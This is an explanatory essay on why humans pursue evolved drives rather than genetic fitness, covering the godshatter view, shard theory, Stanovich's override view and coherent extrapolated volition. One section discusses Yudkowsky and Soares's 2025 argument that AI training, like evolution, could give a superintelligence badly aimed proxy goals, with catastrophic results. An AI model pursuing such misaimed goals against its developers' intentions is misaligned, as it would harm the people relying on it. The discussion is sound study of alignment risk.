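# Evolved human drives: the godshatter view, reflective override, and which of them coherent extrapolated volition assumes

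## Why humans do not pursue the goal that evolution selected for

An evolved drive is a motive whose basic form natural selection explains, such as hunger, sexual desire, love of kin or the desire for status. These drives became part of human nature because, over a very long time, people who had them left more descendants than people who lacked them. Yet hardly anyone who is hungry or in love is trying to leave descendants, and many people act on these drives in ways that leave them with fewer. This gap between what selection favoured and what people want is a starting point for arguments about human values. Some writers think people should live by their evolved drives, while others think careful thought should correct them. Both sides rely on biology that is easy to get slightly wrong.

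### Inclusive fitness

Natural selection happens when organisms differ in inherited ways that affect how many copies of their genes reach later generations. A gene variant that makes its bearers better at raising offspring becomes more common. So does a variant that makes its bearers help their relatives, who are likely to carry the same variant, provided that helping does not reduce the bearers' own reproduction too much. Natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in getting its genes copied, including the copies its relatives pass on.

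In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition under which a gene for helping relatives spreads, rb > c. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the relative carries the same gene through common descent, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and c is the number the helper gives up. For full siblings r is one half. If a woman forgoes one child and her sister thereby raises three more, rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so a gene that disposes people to such help becomes more common. If the sister raises only one more, the gene becomes rarer. The gene can spread without anyone doing this calculation, because it is enough for its carriers to feel warmth towards their sisters.

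In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness in this sense as a property of a design, the average number of offspring produced by animals with that design. This differs from the number of children one person has, which depends heavily on luck.

### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a feature that spread through a species because it helped ancestors pass on their genes. The lens of the eye is one, and Symons counts the taste for sugar as another. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms are adaptation-executers, meaning that they run the mechanisms selection built into their ancestors rather than calculating what would maximize their fitness now. Much of the later discussion takes this view for granted.

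Humans do not pursue the goal that evolution selected for because selection cannot adjust what one person does in a particular situation. As Tooby and Cosmides (1990) explain in *The Past Explains the Present*, an organism receives its genes at conception, so everything it meets afterwards comes later than the selection that shaped those genes. Selection can only make some mechanisms more common than others, over many generations, according to how well they worked on average. When someone's behavior today raises fitness other than by chance, it does so because an old mechanism is operating in a present that still resembles the past in the ways the mechanism depends on. The mechanism keeps operating even if that resemblance disappears.

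Tooby and Cosmides define the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the conditions that affected fitness while an adaptation was evolving, not as a particular place such as the African savanna. The eye and the capacity for language therefore have somewhat different ancestral environments.

Symons argues that a brain cannot contain a general rule of maximizing offspring. Drawing on earlier work by Cosmides and Tooby, he compares a desire for fitness to a chess program whose only rule is "win", which gives the program no way to tell which move brings a win closer. An animal can perceive sweetness or an infant's cry, but it cannot perceive what a meal or a mate will do to the number of its genes several generations on. *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a weaker claim. It argues that a creature could in principle have an urge to maximize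 its fitness and a brain big enough to work out how, but that humans have not been clever for long enough for selection to produce this. The weaker claim seems safer, since a modern person who has read some biology could decide to pursue fitness. Both claims imply that humans today have no evolved desire to maximize fitness.

### Sugar and fat

For most of human prehistory calories were scarce, and sweet or fatty foods were among the richest sources of them. People who liked such foods ate more of them when they could, and were more likely to survive and raise children. Selection produced a narrow mechanism, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuits in the brain, and it makes the eater want more food like what they just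 ate. It does not detect whether calories are scarce in the wider society.

Today the same sensor responds to cheap chocolate and ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than any food of fifty thousand years ago. People who already have more calories than they need still find ice cream delicious. They also don't start to crave leaves and nuts when their bread lacks the micronutrients those foods once supplied.

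Yudkowsky extends the chain from chocolate to weight gain to fewer dates to fewer children, so that the taste now works against the outcome that made it common. He asserts those last links without measuring them, but the argument doesn't need them, because Symons argues that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive now. Even if chocolate lovers had as many children as everyone else, the taste would have the same history and work the same way. Symons suggests that fast food may reveal more about the design of human appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, since a new environment serves as a natural experiment.

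### Contraception

Contraception makes the gap between human drives and evolution's goal clearer, because it lets a couple satisfy their desire for sex while avoiding pregnancy, the result that made the desire common. Among human ancestors, sex led to pregnancy often enough that wanting sex was usually enough to produce children. Selection built sexual attraction, sexual pleasure and attachment to infants, none of which requires any thought about reproduction. Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, his essay on human values, that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. He adds that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and that the brain doesn't check whether sex will lead to reproduction before it delivers sexual pleasure.

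Contraceptive use and low fertility are both common. According to the World Health Organization's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2023), 874 million of the world's 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 were using modern contraceptives in 2021, and another 164 million had an unmet need for contraception. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population replaces itself at roughly 2.1 births per woman. *Did you know?*, a note in the online population research magazine N-IUSSP, reports from UN data that fertility in 2024 was below that level in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which hold 68 per cent of the world's people.

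Birth rates alone are weak evidence about motives. Housing costs and late marriage also lower them, and a small family could in principle serve fitness if better-provided children went on to have more children. Symons argues more directly that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because they can see couples of ordinary means with very large families, but few want to do the same. The Astral Codex Ten post adds that a man whose driving goal was to have as many children as possible would donate as much as he could to sperm banks, and hardly any man organizes his life around this.

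Symons also records Tooby's caution that there are vastly more humans now than before agriculture, so their behaviour since then cannot have been too bad for their genes. Adaptation-executers may do very well in a new environment, but a wish to spread their genes would not explain their success.

### Is "executer" just another word for "maximizer"?

Some people think the contrast between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness confuses two levels of description. A chess computer chooses moves that maximize its chances of winning, and it does so by executing instructions. An organism might likewise maximize its expected fitness by executing adaptations. In that case, people's use of condoms and taste for chocolate would show only that their expectations are out of date.

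Tooby and Cosmides allow that treating animals as if they maximized fitness can be a useful guide for research, as long as nobody forgets that it is a metaphor. But people differ from a chess computer, whose program represents the position, scores how good it is, and searches for moves that raise the score. Human brains contain goals, such as finding food or keeping a baby safe, but they have no built-in score for fitness. Tooby and Cosmides think people confuse natural selection with goal-seeking psychological mechanisms because both involve feedback, and then attribute evolution's supposed purpose to the organism.

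The descriptions also make different predictions once conditions change. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated boys and girls who grew up together in small groups from infancy lacked sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism against incest that estimates kinship from how much time two people spent together in their first years, and reduces attraction accordingly. This cue was reliable among ancestral foragers but not on the kibbutz. Young people there knew that their companions were not their siblings, so anyone calculating fitness from the available facts would have had no reason to avoid them as partners.

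The maximizing description adds no predictions to a description of the mechanism if the outdated expectation belongs to the mechanism and not to the person, as a defender could argue. "Expectation" is then only a name for whatever the mechanism does. The kibbutz case is perhaps better as an illustration than as a proof, since Tooby and Cosmides describe the incest-avoidance mechanism as only putatively typical of the species.

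Nate Soares (2022), in *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, uses introspection to test whether people pursue fitness. He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does the same work for your fitness more efficiently, while exactly offsetting any loss of appeal to potential mates. In a second offer, someone would kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A true fitness maximizer would gladly accept both offers. Soares would refuse, and he expects that most people would too. Introspection is generally unreliable evidence about motives, but it is hard to see how a hidden goal of fitness could explain refusing an offer that is stipulated to serve fitness.

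### Cause, motive and worth

Human fathers love their children because they descend from ancestors whose care kept their children alive. But a father who sits up all night with a sick daughter wants her to get well, not to make copies of his genes. Soares asks whether parents would protest that almost all the value at stake had gone if their children could move to silicon and leave their genomes behind. He thinks the parents would still love them. The LessWrong post *some humans are fitness maximizers* makes the opposing case. One reply grants that evolution put parental care in place for reasons of fitness, but objects that this "doesn't make them your reasons".

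Whether the father's love is good is another separate question. Selection plausibly explains the appetite for revenge as well as it explains parental love, yet most people judge the two very differently. Yudkowsky separates the same questions in his essay on taste buds. People like sugar because a long line of ancestors who liked it reproduced, though liking it may have the opposite effect today. He writes that the meaning of eating chocolate is "between you and your moral philosophy". He thinks chocolate tastes good and wishes it were less harmful, and he would accept a change to either the chocolate or his own biochemistry.

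People who confuse these questions tend to make one of two mistakes. They may infer a secret motive from a cause, as if the father really wanted descendants, or infer a standard from it, as if people without children were malfunctioning. Symons objects to describing behaviour as "off track". A hand with six fingers departs from the design of the species, he argues, but no part of the human design specifies maximizing fitness, so people who fail to maximize it are not departing from that design. Whether learning the cause of a value can ever weaken the case for it is a harder question, and philosophers dispute the answer.

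### Desires about desires

People approve or disapprove of their own drives, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based his account of what a person is on this capacity. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires. Peter Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* gives the example of someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie and wishes that he did not. For Frankfurt, such a person has freedom of the will to the extent that he is free to want what he wants to want. Other animals have first-order desires, and some seem to deliberate, but Frankfurt thought that only humans have second-order desires.

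Yudkowsky is willing to have his biochemistry altered so that chocolate would harm him less. This willingness is not a second-order desire, as a wish to stop wanting chocolate would be, because he is content to go on wanting it. A second-order desire also should not automatically override the desire it is about. A person who wishes he didn't want a cookie may be thinking of his health, but shame also leads people to wish they didn't want harmless pleasures.

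Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree in wanting. He uses "volition" to mean what a person would choose with better knowledge and reflection, rather than what they decide now. "We may want things we don't want to want," he writes in the same paper, and evolved drives are obvious candidates. Yet his godshatter view holds that human values consist of the many fragments left by selection, and that these are worth keeping. The biologist Richard Dawkins and the psychologist Keith Stanovich lean towards reflective override, in which people overrule or revise a drive if they judge on reflection that it should not guide them. These views raise the question of whether people should treat drives that exist because they once helped genes to spread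 as their values or as material to be corrected.

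## The godshatter view: evolved fragments as the substance of human values

The godshatter view takes its name from *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay Yudkowsky published in November 2007. He borrowed the word from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a dying superhuman mind leaves fragments of itself in a man's head. In Yudkowsky's essay, the god is natural selection and the fragments are human desires. Most of the essay explains how selection for a single criterion, inclusive fitness, produced creatures who want many different things. He says only near the end that this is a good outcome, and he defends that judgement much more briefly than he explains the history.

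### From one criterion to many desires

Yudkowsky imagines agents who want only inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had worked out that starving people have no children, and they would give up candy as soon as it reduced their fitness. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden, and would then kill herself.

He thinks such agents are possible in principle. An agent that wants to reproduce, and knows that starvation would prevent it, will eat even without a separate drive to eat, which answers an objection people sometimes raise, that an animal without this drive would starve. Likewise, an agent that knows aimless investigation is often useful will investigate aimlessly without a separate drive for curiosity. This seems to conflict with Symons's argument that a brain cannot run on a general rule of maximizing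 offspring, since the rule doesn't specify which actions help. Yudkowsky's imagined agents avoid the problem because they are born knowing which actions help.

The order in which human abilities evolved explains why humans are not like this. Animals learned from rewards long before any animal could plan far ahead. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps an animal alive through winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. Yudkowsky argues that no brain before those of human ancestors could follow that chain, so selection favoured brains to which an apple tasted good. A useful reward had to follow a behaviour soon enough for the animal to learn from it, and it had to correlate with reproduction in the long run. Eating met both conditions, as did building nests, scaring off competitors and helping siblings.

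Human ancestors later evolved brains that could plan for many kinds of problems, and they used this ability to get what they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky calls this a hack, far simpler than building a fitness maximizer from scratch. Someone could work out how to trap an animal or win an ally without knowing how meat or allies affected reproduction.

A human engineer would have refactored the system at this point, replacing the rewards with one explicit goal and writing down as facts everything the rewards had encoded, such as that fatty food usually helps. Selection cannot do this because it works through small changes, each of which has to be beneficial by itself, and an agent with the goal but without the facts would do badly. The goal, inclusive fitness, is also hard to state. For example, chimpanzees share 95 per cent of a person's genes by Yudkowsky's figure, but they don't count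 as relatives because inclusive fitness depends on shared variation within a population. Biologists have understood the full range of causes of reproductive success, such as reciprocal altruism and costly signalling, only for perhaps fifty years.

So the rewards stayed, and people came to want the things that had triggered those rewards. Yudkowsky writes that "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." A utility function rates each possible outcome on a single scale by how much an agent wants it. He uses "thousand" rhetorically and does not try to count the drives.

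### Four claims

The godshatter view combines four claims, which people can accept or reject separately:

- The causal claim is that human drives came about in the way just described.
- The constitutive claim is that human values consist of these drives.
- The evaluative claim is that this is a good thing and that people should keep the drives.
- The no-outside-judge claim is that nobody can assess the drives from a standpoint that owes nothing to them.

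Neither the causal claim nor the constitutive claim implies the other. The drives could have exactly this history and still be only part of what people value, if people also get values from experience, culture or argument. Human values could also consist of these drives even if a designer, rather than evolution, had installed them in everyone.

Neither the claim that human drives evolved nor the claim that human values consist of them implies that the drives are good. Both claims could be true of a species whose drives were mostly cruel, and that would give nobody a reason to keep those drives. Concluding that drives are good requires a further judgement about which ones are worth having.

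The constitutive claim implies a modest form of the no-outside-judge claim. If everything a person values comes from evolved drives, then anyone who judges one drive must be using others. Some other standard might still exist, but humans would not be using it. The lack of an outside judge is also not an endorsement of the drives, because people may still use some of them to condemn others.

### How much of the history is secure?

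The general outline is the most secure part because it follows from how selection works. Explanations of particular drives are much less secure. In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue from July 2008, Yudkowsky suggests that humans find flowers beautiful because healthy flowers were a sign of fertile land, which was likely to bear fruit and probably to feed prey. Readers asked for similar explanations of fugues, sunsets and iridescent beetles. Others responded that rainbows meant sun and water, and therefore plants and prey, and that music began as an imitation of the sounds of the hunt, and men later used it to attract mates. Another reader objected that these were guesses, and that finding the true explanations would take cross-cultural studies and clever experiments.

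Some pleasures may not need an explanation of this kind. Music might please people because it stimulates pattern-recognition abilities that evolved for other purposes. A love of Bach would then depend on evolved mechanisms, even though no ancestor had more children because of it. The causal claim can allow for such by-products if it is only that selection produced the basic rewards, not everything people have learned to enjoy through them.

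### Inherited drives and learned values

A more serious objection is that people learn many of their values. In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed this idea as shard theory. On their account, genes supply crude rewards, such as pleasure at a sweet taste, and learning builds values out of them. A toddler who enjoys juice comes to want the carton in the fridge and later the company of the grandmother who pours it. Pope and Turner call these learned dispositions "shards" and think that most shards pursue goals only in the limited sense that a thermostat does.

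They argue that genes can build the blink reflex directly because the same wiring works in every baby. A fear of death is harder to specify. A child forms the idea of death from experience, and it may end up in different cells in different brains, so genes have no fixed place to attach the fear. The desire for banknotes is an even clearer case of something that develops reliably in many adults although no gene encodes it.

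The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this argument would also imply that genes can't build spines or retinas. Genes build these organs, like the brain, by affecting how they develop, and variants that lead to more useful brains spread. This doesn't require genes to locate anything in the adult brain. Miller also appealed to heritability, the share of the differences among people that genetic differences account for. Twin studies find that many values, including political and religious attitudes, are partly heritable.

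Heritability is weaker evidence here than it may seem, because it measures how much of the difference between people genes explain, not how far genes build a trait. Nearly everyone has two hands, and most of those with fewer lost one in an accident, so the number of a person's hands is barely heritable even though genes build hands. Shard theory also predicts that values will be partly heritable, because if genes make one child more fearful than another, the two will learn different values from similar lives. The twin studies count against the view that genes have no influence on values, which Pope and Turner don't hold.

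The two sides turned out to be fairly close. Turner agreed that selection had shaped people to care more about their own group. He denied only that genes could specify a circuit that responds exclusively to thoughts about death. Miller was thinking mostly of the bodily systems that keep animals alive, such as the backward-facing eyes that jumping spiders use to spot predators. Yudkowsky's essay is compatible with both positions, because it describes genes that make fatty food rewarding and an animal that has to learn which prey is tastiest.

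Culture raises a similar problem. In the comments on another of Yudkowsky's essays, a reader named Elliot asked why he attributed so much to genes and nothing to memes (ideas that pass from person to person). Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think any human emotions came from culture, and that human psychology strongly constrains which culture people acquire. He may be right about emotions, but peoples with the same emotions have disagreed about slavery, so his answer doesn't settle where their values come from.

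Yudkowsky's treatment of Mohandas Gandhi in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* suggests that he would accept this. One speaker in the dialogue asks how selection could have produced a man who turned the other cheek. The other replies that Gandhi acted on his beliefs about what people should do. When the first speaker objects that this could explain any behaviour, the second adds that humans evolved the ability to argue about what should be done. They also have built-in intuitions about fairness and duty, an aversion to pain, empathy, and something like a preference for simple moral principles. Together, perhaps with help from cultural selection, these produced the principle that you should not hurt people, with no exceptions. This longer answer still would not have allowed anyone to predict Gandhi, but it implies that some human values are not drives, since humans have no evolved drive never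 to hurt anyone.

The claim that evolved drives make up human values therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which people build their values out of those drives through learning, imitation and argument. On this version, people still could not derive their values from reason alone, but people with the same drives could end up with different values.

It also makes the step from many drives to complicated values less certain. The LessWrong wiki's summary of *Thou Art Godshatter* says we shouldn't expect human values to be simple, given where they came from. That seems right about what people want now. But Gandhi's principle is simpler than the intuitions behind it, and someone who thought about their drives for long enough might end up caring about fewer things. We can't tell from the history of the drives whether that would happen.

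### The same story in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the evolutionary story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an analogy for how training an AI could go wrong. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrated it with the taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to eat healthily and now leads them to eat Oreos and Doritos. The small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew once technology gave them more options.

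The book also argues that aliens who had studied human taste buds could work out that humans would like something fatty, sweet and salty, but would not predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well.

The causal claim has hardly changed since 2007. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, offers the guess that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many shallow drives, a little like a squirrel's, and would inherit a mess of badly aimed goals from it. As in the earlier essay, the drives come first and the intelligence that serves them comes later. The supplement compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles.

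Critics have attacked the analogy between evolution and AI training. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* discusses the claim that people who drink diet soda defy what evolution wanted, because sucralose is sweet but provides no energy. The reviewer objects that evolution wasn't trying to get anyone to eat calorie-dense food. This is right, but the causal claim doesn't require evolution to have goals. Describing the invention of diet soda as a failure is harder to defend, because evolution has no intentions, whereas an AI developer has intentions that a system can fail to meet. Another critic argues that an AI's training corresponds to a person's lifetime, not to the history of the species. On that view, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and enjoyed it, so the example shows no gap between training and result.

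In 2007 Yudkowsky was glad that natural selection's single criterion, reproductive fitness, had splintered into many human drives, but in 2025 he and Soares expected something similar in AI to be a catastrophe. These attitudes are consistent because he approves, as a human, of the particular drives that humans have, and he never held that splintered goals are good in general.

### Why keep the fragments?

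*Thou Art Godshatter* defends having many desires by comparing humans with the fitness maximizers from the start of the essay. Yudkowsky asks what people who cared only about fitness would do with a billion galaxies, and whether they should fill the galaxies with maximally efficient replicators. Being made of many desires "isn't always fun", he writes, but it isn't boring. Humans have tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge, so they find a universe of replicators unappealing. He admits, with a "So what?", that these tastes come from the same source as all the other drives.

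This gives people a good reason not to want to become fitness maximizers. It doesn't address whether they should prefer their current drives to a slightly different set, such as the same drives without envy. Yudkowsky also doesn't claim to derive his verdict from evolutionary history. He writes, "And this is well, I think, though I'm a human who says so."

Even if the drives evolved only as a means to fitness, people who value them for their own sake seem to have no reason to replace them with something that serves fitness better. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued for the opposite view using Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue scored positions by some 8,000 features, but it was built to win, and a programmer who knew that goal could discard the features and find new ones. Another reader replied that if Deep Blue had loved the features for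 their own sake, it would have had no reason to care what its programmer wanted. This reply fits Soares's refusal to trade his enjoyment of art for something that would serve his fitness better.

In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that losing a single value could ruin the future. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care what they are about. It would feel that it had made discoveries and helped a friend without having done either.

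Yudkowsky regards human boredom, the desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, as a particular product of human evolution rather than something every intelligent being would have. Any agent that learns has to divide its effort between exploring for better options and exploiting the best one it has found. But in his view, most possible agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option indefinitely. In a comment, he rated the probability that an evolved alien species would share human boredom as medium, compared with high for some analogue of pleasure and pain and low for a sense of humour.

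Yudkowsky states his conclusion in the essay without a full defence, which he says would draw on three quarters of his blog posts. The thought experiments support a narrower conclusion. He claims that any one of several losses would destroy all value, but he explicitly does not claim this of every loss. So the argument is a reason to be very careful about removing a drive whose role nobody understands, and a much weaker reason to keep a drive that people understand and dislike.

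A reader named Patrick gave hatred of outsiders as an example of the second sort of drive, because it also evolved and most people in the discussion would prefer to be without it. Carl Shulman asked whether Patrick would also give up his special care for family and friends, and warned that removing large parts of one's personality is a real loss. Patrick thought people could keep the affection without the hatred. He wanted to be rid of hatred because it conflicted with other things he valued, including rationality and a wider altruism.

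Yudkowsky leaves room for changes like this. He wants the future to inherit human "metamorals" as well as human morals, and he writes that people always abandon an old rule because of some higher one. The drives may not last unless people take care to preserve them. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that selection favours creatures that behave roughly as if they wanted many descendants. Yudkowsky thinks that a billion more years of selection might produce true fitness maximizers, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*, and he wants to avoid that.

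### Is admiring love a bias?

Yudkowsky praises love more than any other evolved drive, and some of his readers doubted that it deserves this. In the comments on *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a reader named Temple suggested that the admiration might be a bias. He argued that people can cooperate and raise children without love, that love leads to broken hearts and divorces, and that people use it to make claims on one another. If people really thought love was so good, he reasoned, they would treat these harms as urgent problems to solve instead of ignoring them.

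Another commenter replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs", meaning that valuing something is not a belief about it and so can't be irrational. This answers only part of the challenge, because Temple also made the factual claim that people underestimate the harm love does, and they can certainly be wrong about that. Someone who values love and learns that jealousy causes much of the harm has a reason to try to change how they love.

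A reader named Fox asked whether the dialogue would argue equally well for passing on religion if "theistic spirituality" replaced love. Nick Tarleton answered that he read the dialogue as an explanation, not an argument. He wrote that if it argued for anything, it was for "those parts of our psychology we really want to keep", not for everything evolution had given people. A further reply was that spirituality is what many people most want to keep.

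Tarleton's answer makes the evaluative claim more plausible, but it depends on who "we" are, because people disagree about what to keep. Knowing that all their drives evolved doesn't help them decide. Some of the disagreement may come from disagreement about facts. One commenter pointed out that people could keep the feeling of awe and discard the belief in God, if that belief is false. Other disagreements might persist even among people who agreed on all the facts.

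### Judging the drives from inside

In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, one speaker marvels that a process as cruel as natural selection produced creatures who praise love and beauty. The other thinks this is circular, because selection gave humans the same values by which they judge the result wonderful. The first speaker tries to argue for beauty and altruism from first principles, saying that beauty leads people to create new complexity and that altruism gives life a higher meaning than selfishness. The second answers that these reasons just rely on slightly different human values, and would not move "a ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind that began with no values at all.

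This shows that no argument could persuade every possible mind, but it does not rule out a moral standard that holds independently of human minds. A mind that accepted no rules of inference would be unmoved by any proof in arithmetic, yet seven would still be prime. C. S. Lewis, for example, thought that cultures across the world had recognized an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. Yudkowsky's main reply to such views is that it would be too great a coincidence for selection to have led people to such a law. How strong that reply is depends on whether evolutionary debunking arguments work.

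He has another reply that does not depend on them. The second speaker asks why, if something beyond humanity told people what is good, they should pay more attention to it than to their existence as humans. If they obey it because it is kind or wise, they are relying on their own regard for kindness and wisdom. In *Value is Fragile* Yudkowsky similarly argues that changing human morals for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion exists physically only in human brains. This is persuasive about where people have to start, but it does not show that the criterion is about human brains, since human knowledge of physics is also stored in brains and describes the world outside them.

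Even if Yudkowsky is right that humans have no outside standard for judging their drives, they often judge one drive by others. A man who wants revenge on his brother may also love him and be ashamed of wanting revenge. His anger, love and shame all have evolutionary histories, so he can't decide between them by asking which one evolved.

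## The override view: reasoning against evolved drives

The override view holds that people should resist any evolved drive that they reject on reflection. A man who is ashamed of wanting revenge on his brother is already doing this. The idea is older than modern genetics. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley claimed that "social progress means a checking of the cosmic process at every step". He used "the cosmic process" to mean nature's struggle for existence. David Goslee's *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation* places the line late in Huxley's career.

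Dawkins gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1976, at the end of *The Selfish Gene*, where he claimed that humans alone can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself and passes on its structure largely intact. Genes are replicators, and Dawkins calls the organisms that carry them vehicles. "Selfish" and "tyranny" are metaphors, because genes have no aims. A gene's "interest" is whatever would increase its share of the copies.

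Other animals also fail to spread their genes, as when a moth flies into a flame, but humans can find out what selection favoured and decide to do something else. Dawkins writes elsewhere in the book that people who understand their genes may be able to "upset their designs, something which no other species has ever aspired to".

### Stanovich's two kinds of thinking

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich tries to explain how a brain that genes built could reason against its evolved drives. He keeps Dawkins's harshest terms, such as "robot" and "survival machine", because he hopes that disturbed readers will want to change how they think. He also attacks the comforting idea that genes exist to make copies of people. A child gets half of each parent's genes, and by the fifth generation a descendant shares only one thirty-second of an ancestor's genes, so descendants aren't copies of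 their ancestors.

A Prospect magazine review of the book explains the robot comparison with a story. You have your body frozen for 500 years and design a robot to keep it safe. You can't foresee every danger, so you make the robot intelligent enough to work out its own solutions. But a robot that can think for itself may start to pursue its own objectives instead of yours. You stand for the genes, and the robot stands for a human being.

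Stanovich describes the same arrangement as a leash. A bacterium's genes may specify exactly how it responds to each condition, which is a short leash. Animals that live longer and meet more varied problems need a longer one. In her review of his book, Susan Blackmore repeats his comparison with a Mars explorer. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer a vehicle from Earth, so NASA's engineers had to give it general goals and enough flexibility to carry out the mission itself.

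On this account, human brains contain both kinds of control. Stanovich calls the short-leash part the autonomous set of systems, or TASS. These systems are fast, operate whether or not the person wants them to, and are largely unaffected by what the person knows. They produce hunger and sexual arousal, recognise faces, and keep people upright when they walk. The long-leash part is the analytic system, which reasons one step at a time and can consider situations that don't exist. Because the analytic system is slow and can't handle much at once, the autonomous systems control most behaviour.

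Stanovich also distinguishes two standards for judging behaviour. Behaviour is evolutionarily rational if it serves the genes, and instrumentally rational if it fulfils the person's own goals. The two standards often agree, since a dead person can't raise children. They disagree about a chocolate bar when food is plentiful, and there the analytic system can use what it knows about diet to resist the craving. In steps, his argument is as follows:

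1. What helped genes to spread and what fulfils a person's own goals usually coincide, but sometimes they diverge.
2. Where they diverge, the autonomous systems tend to produce the behaviour that served the genes.
3. The analytic system can notice this and overrule them.
4. People should act for their own goals, not for the spread of their genes.
5. People also pick up harmful goals from their culture, so they have to examine their goals as well as their impulses.
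6. They should therefore overrule drives that conflict with goals they endorse, and try to bring their desires into line with their second-order desires.

### Do automatic responses serve the genes?

Stanovich accuses evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides and Tooby, of overlooking that what benefits genes can differ from what benefits people. He thinks they are too quick to explain reasoning errors as adaptations to the ancestral environment, and that they hardly recognise the analytic system. In *Adaptationism* (2021), Cosmides and Tooby accept that methods from mathematics, economics and philosophy help people with new problems such as doing science or understanding markets. But they hold that nothing justifies measuring human rationality against methods developed for these modern goals.

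This is reasonable as a claim about how well selection shaped the mind, because selection could not adapt it to problems that did not yet exist. But it doesn't help someone choosing a mortgage. Her goal is a modern one, and intuitions that suited foragers may still lead her to a bad loan.

In his 2006 review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, the philosopher Sven Walter agrees with Stanovich about fat and sugar but doubts that errors of reasoning have the same explanation. In the Linda problem, people read a description of a politically outspoken woman. Many then judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People also choose insurance that costs $80 a month with no deductible over insurance that costs $40 a month with a $400 yearly deductible, even though the first costs $960 a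 year and the second at most $880. Walter asks how such mistakes could have benefited anyone's genes.

Stanovich could reply that the quick habits behind these mistakes, such as judging people by how well they fit a type, helped even though the mistakes themselves never did. That is plausible, but it makes the conflict between genes and people less important. Someone who overpays for insurance has made a mistake rather than served their genes at their own expense, so correcting it isn't a rebellion against those genes.

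Many automatic responses also come from experience. A diner may avoid a dish without thinking because it was unpleasant last time, then order it after hearing that the restaurant has a new chef. The analytic system is overruling a learned response, not an evolved drive. So override is a general ability to correct quick responses, including those that come from evolved drives.

### The reasoning mind evolved too

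In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Over and Evans (2001) note that Stanovich and his collaborator Richard West tie the analytic system mainly to reasoning well by normative standards, not to evolutionary rationality. Yet natural selection presumably produced this system too, which suggests that it helped human ancestors reproduce. Relying on it against the genes may therefore seem strange.

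The long leash provides an answer. A general ability to plan was useful to human ancestors because it could serve goals that nobody could list in advance. It can also serve goals that do nothing for reproduction, such as proving theorems. Like a taste bud, reasoning keeps working whether or not it still raises fitness.

But this answer applies equally to drives. If reasoning can serve a person's own ends despite its evolutionary history, so can a father's love for his daughter. The division between automatic systems that serve the genes and reasoning that serves the person is therefore only approximate.

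Tom Clark, in a 2006 review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, suggests that the wish to rebel might itself come from genes and culture. Modern people may descend from those who won contests for status, and a taste for independence could have helped them win. Western culture also praises people who do things their own way. Clark doesn't think this defeats the project, because he suspects that most of our autonomy comes from knowing we are not ultimately self-made. Yudkowsky makes a related point in a July 2008 essay. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Rebelling Within Nature*, people who rebel against their own nature are acting in accordance with it, since they could not act any other way.

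### Why side with the person?

Blackmore accepts most of Stanovich's account but asks why reasoning should take the side of the vehicle, the individual human being. Someone could conclude that humans are a scourge and put the whole ecosystem first, or could care more about great science and literature than about any person or species. Stanovich himself denies that there is an inner self in charge of the brain. Blackmore, whose book on memes ends with the words "there is no one to rebel", thinks that people who really accept this have no obvious reason to put the individual first.

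Blackmore's examples are a problem for Stanovich only if a person's "own goals" are limited to their health and happiness. Putting those first would need a defence, and she doesn't find one in the book. If "own goals" covers whatever a person cares about on reflection, then a woman who devotes her life to protecting a forest is pursuing her own goals. Stanovich's hope that people will "define their own autonomous goals" suggests the wider meaning, although examples about diet and drugs suggest the narrower one.

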